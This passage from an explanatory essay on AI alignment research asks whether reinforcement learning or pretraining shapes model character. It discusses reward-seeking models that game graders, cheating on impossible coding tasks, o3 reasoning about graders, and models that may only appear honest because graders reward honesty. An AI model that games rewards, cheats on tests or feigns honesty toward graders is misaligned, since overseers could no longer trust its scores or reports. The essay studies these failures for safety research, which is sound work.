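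If the same amount of training is divided among 100 environments, each habit gets a hundredth of the practice, but reward-seeking is practiced in all of them, so it gains strength at the same rate as any one habit. With 1,000 environments, it gains strength ten times as fast.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, more varied training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments like this one by measurement, since most of the discussion so far has been qualitative.

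By the same reasoning, pretraining plays a large role, because the strategies that are already common when reinforcement learning begins get the most practice. Geodesic Research, where Tice and several colleagues work, calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects the outcome.

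Sincerely trying to do what the developer intended would work as widely as reward-seeking, provided the graders reward it. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting might help, because it lets a model with good motives earn nearly as much reward as one that cheats. Variety in training favours general strategies, but which one the model learns also depends on how accurate the rewards are and what the model was inclined to do before training.

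### Rewarding good behaviour

If rewarding cheating can lead a model to behave badly in other situations, the effects of rewarding good behaviour might also generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with difficult conversations and rewarded answers that showed traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

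The model with the new rewards did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that differed from its training data. Across all 53, its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, the special conversations covered only health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for instance, rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

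To check whether the conversations alone caused the improvement, the researchers reused them with a reward for general helpfulness. That reward produced no significant gains on a representative set of ten evaluations, whereas the rewards for good traits improved seven of them. The reward therefore determined the direction of the change. The persona selection model can explain why health conversations would reduce cheating in code, since a person who is careful and honest about medicine is probably honest about programming too.

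Højmark and colleagues' work suggests a less comforting explanation, which is that the model may have learned that graders like honesty. Such a model would also do well on a wide range of honesty tests, for as long as it believed this about graders. Higher scores alone cannot distinguish it from an honest model. Giving Jagadeesh and colleagues' model conflicting beliefs about graders and users would help to show which kind it is.

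Some evidence suggests that the good behaviour was more than superficial. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. The trait-trained model also resisted later fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. However, in that test the researchers compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement-learning run might have produced the same resistance.

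If a model has a single character, its scores on different alignment tests should also rise and fall together. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, Jagadeesh and colleagues found only a weak average correlation of 0.11. Either the tests are poor measures of character, or much of what they measure is specific to particular situations.

Reinforcement learning can also lead one model to many different characters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen chat model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as the reward. Sixty runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, yet each produced a different result. Some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others declared their answers excellent or wrote hyphenated word salad, which is hard to describe as a character.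 Pretraining had probably supplied many of these roles, but it did not determine which one each run would reach. This was a toy project with an extremely loose reward, and results would probably vary much less under a reward with clear criteria.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Marks and colleagues published their theory after the experiments on insecure code and bird names, so it explains those results after the fact, although older versions of the theory existed. Two later studies tested its implications. Moskvoretskii and colleagues expected to find character traits in models before post-training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour would spread as bad behaviour had. Both found what the theory implied, although the first result would not have surprised its critics.

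Højmark and colleagues began with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, and the o3 checkpoints supported it. Their prediction was not very risky, because earlier work had already found that the model reasoned about graders more often as the same run continued. Tice and colleagues' results can be reconciled with the reward-based view because their post-training was light. The statements about cheese are harder to explain on that view, because both copies of the model received the same fine-tuning and only the earlier documents differed.

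Character and motives may come mostly from pretraining text after a little reinforcement learning and mostly from reward after a lot. Much of the evidence fits this view. The experiments that changed pretraining text used no reinforcement learning, and o3's sensitivity to the grader grew over a long reinforcement-learning run.

But the amount of reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues' models had equal amounts and behaved differently because 5% of their training rewarded different things. In the study of cheating on coding tasks, reinforcement learning produced the broad misbehaviour that the persona selection model would predict, so more reinforcement learning does not always weaken the persona's influence on behaviour.

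In the calculation with 100 environments, if the pretraining text made reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start, training would need 1,000 environments instead before reward-seeking could keep pace with local habits. Real training is far messier, and nobody has measured this trade-off between text and reward in a large model. Tice and colleagues have released their four models, so other researchers could begin by giving all four the same long reinforcement-learning run and checking how much of the 25-point gap remains.
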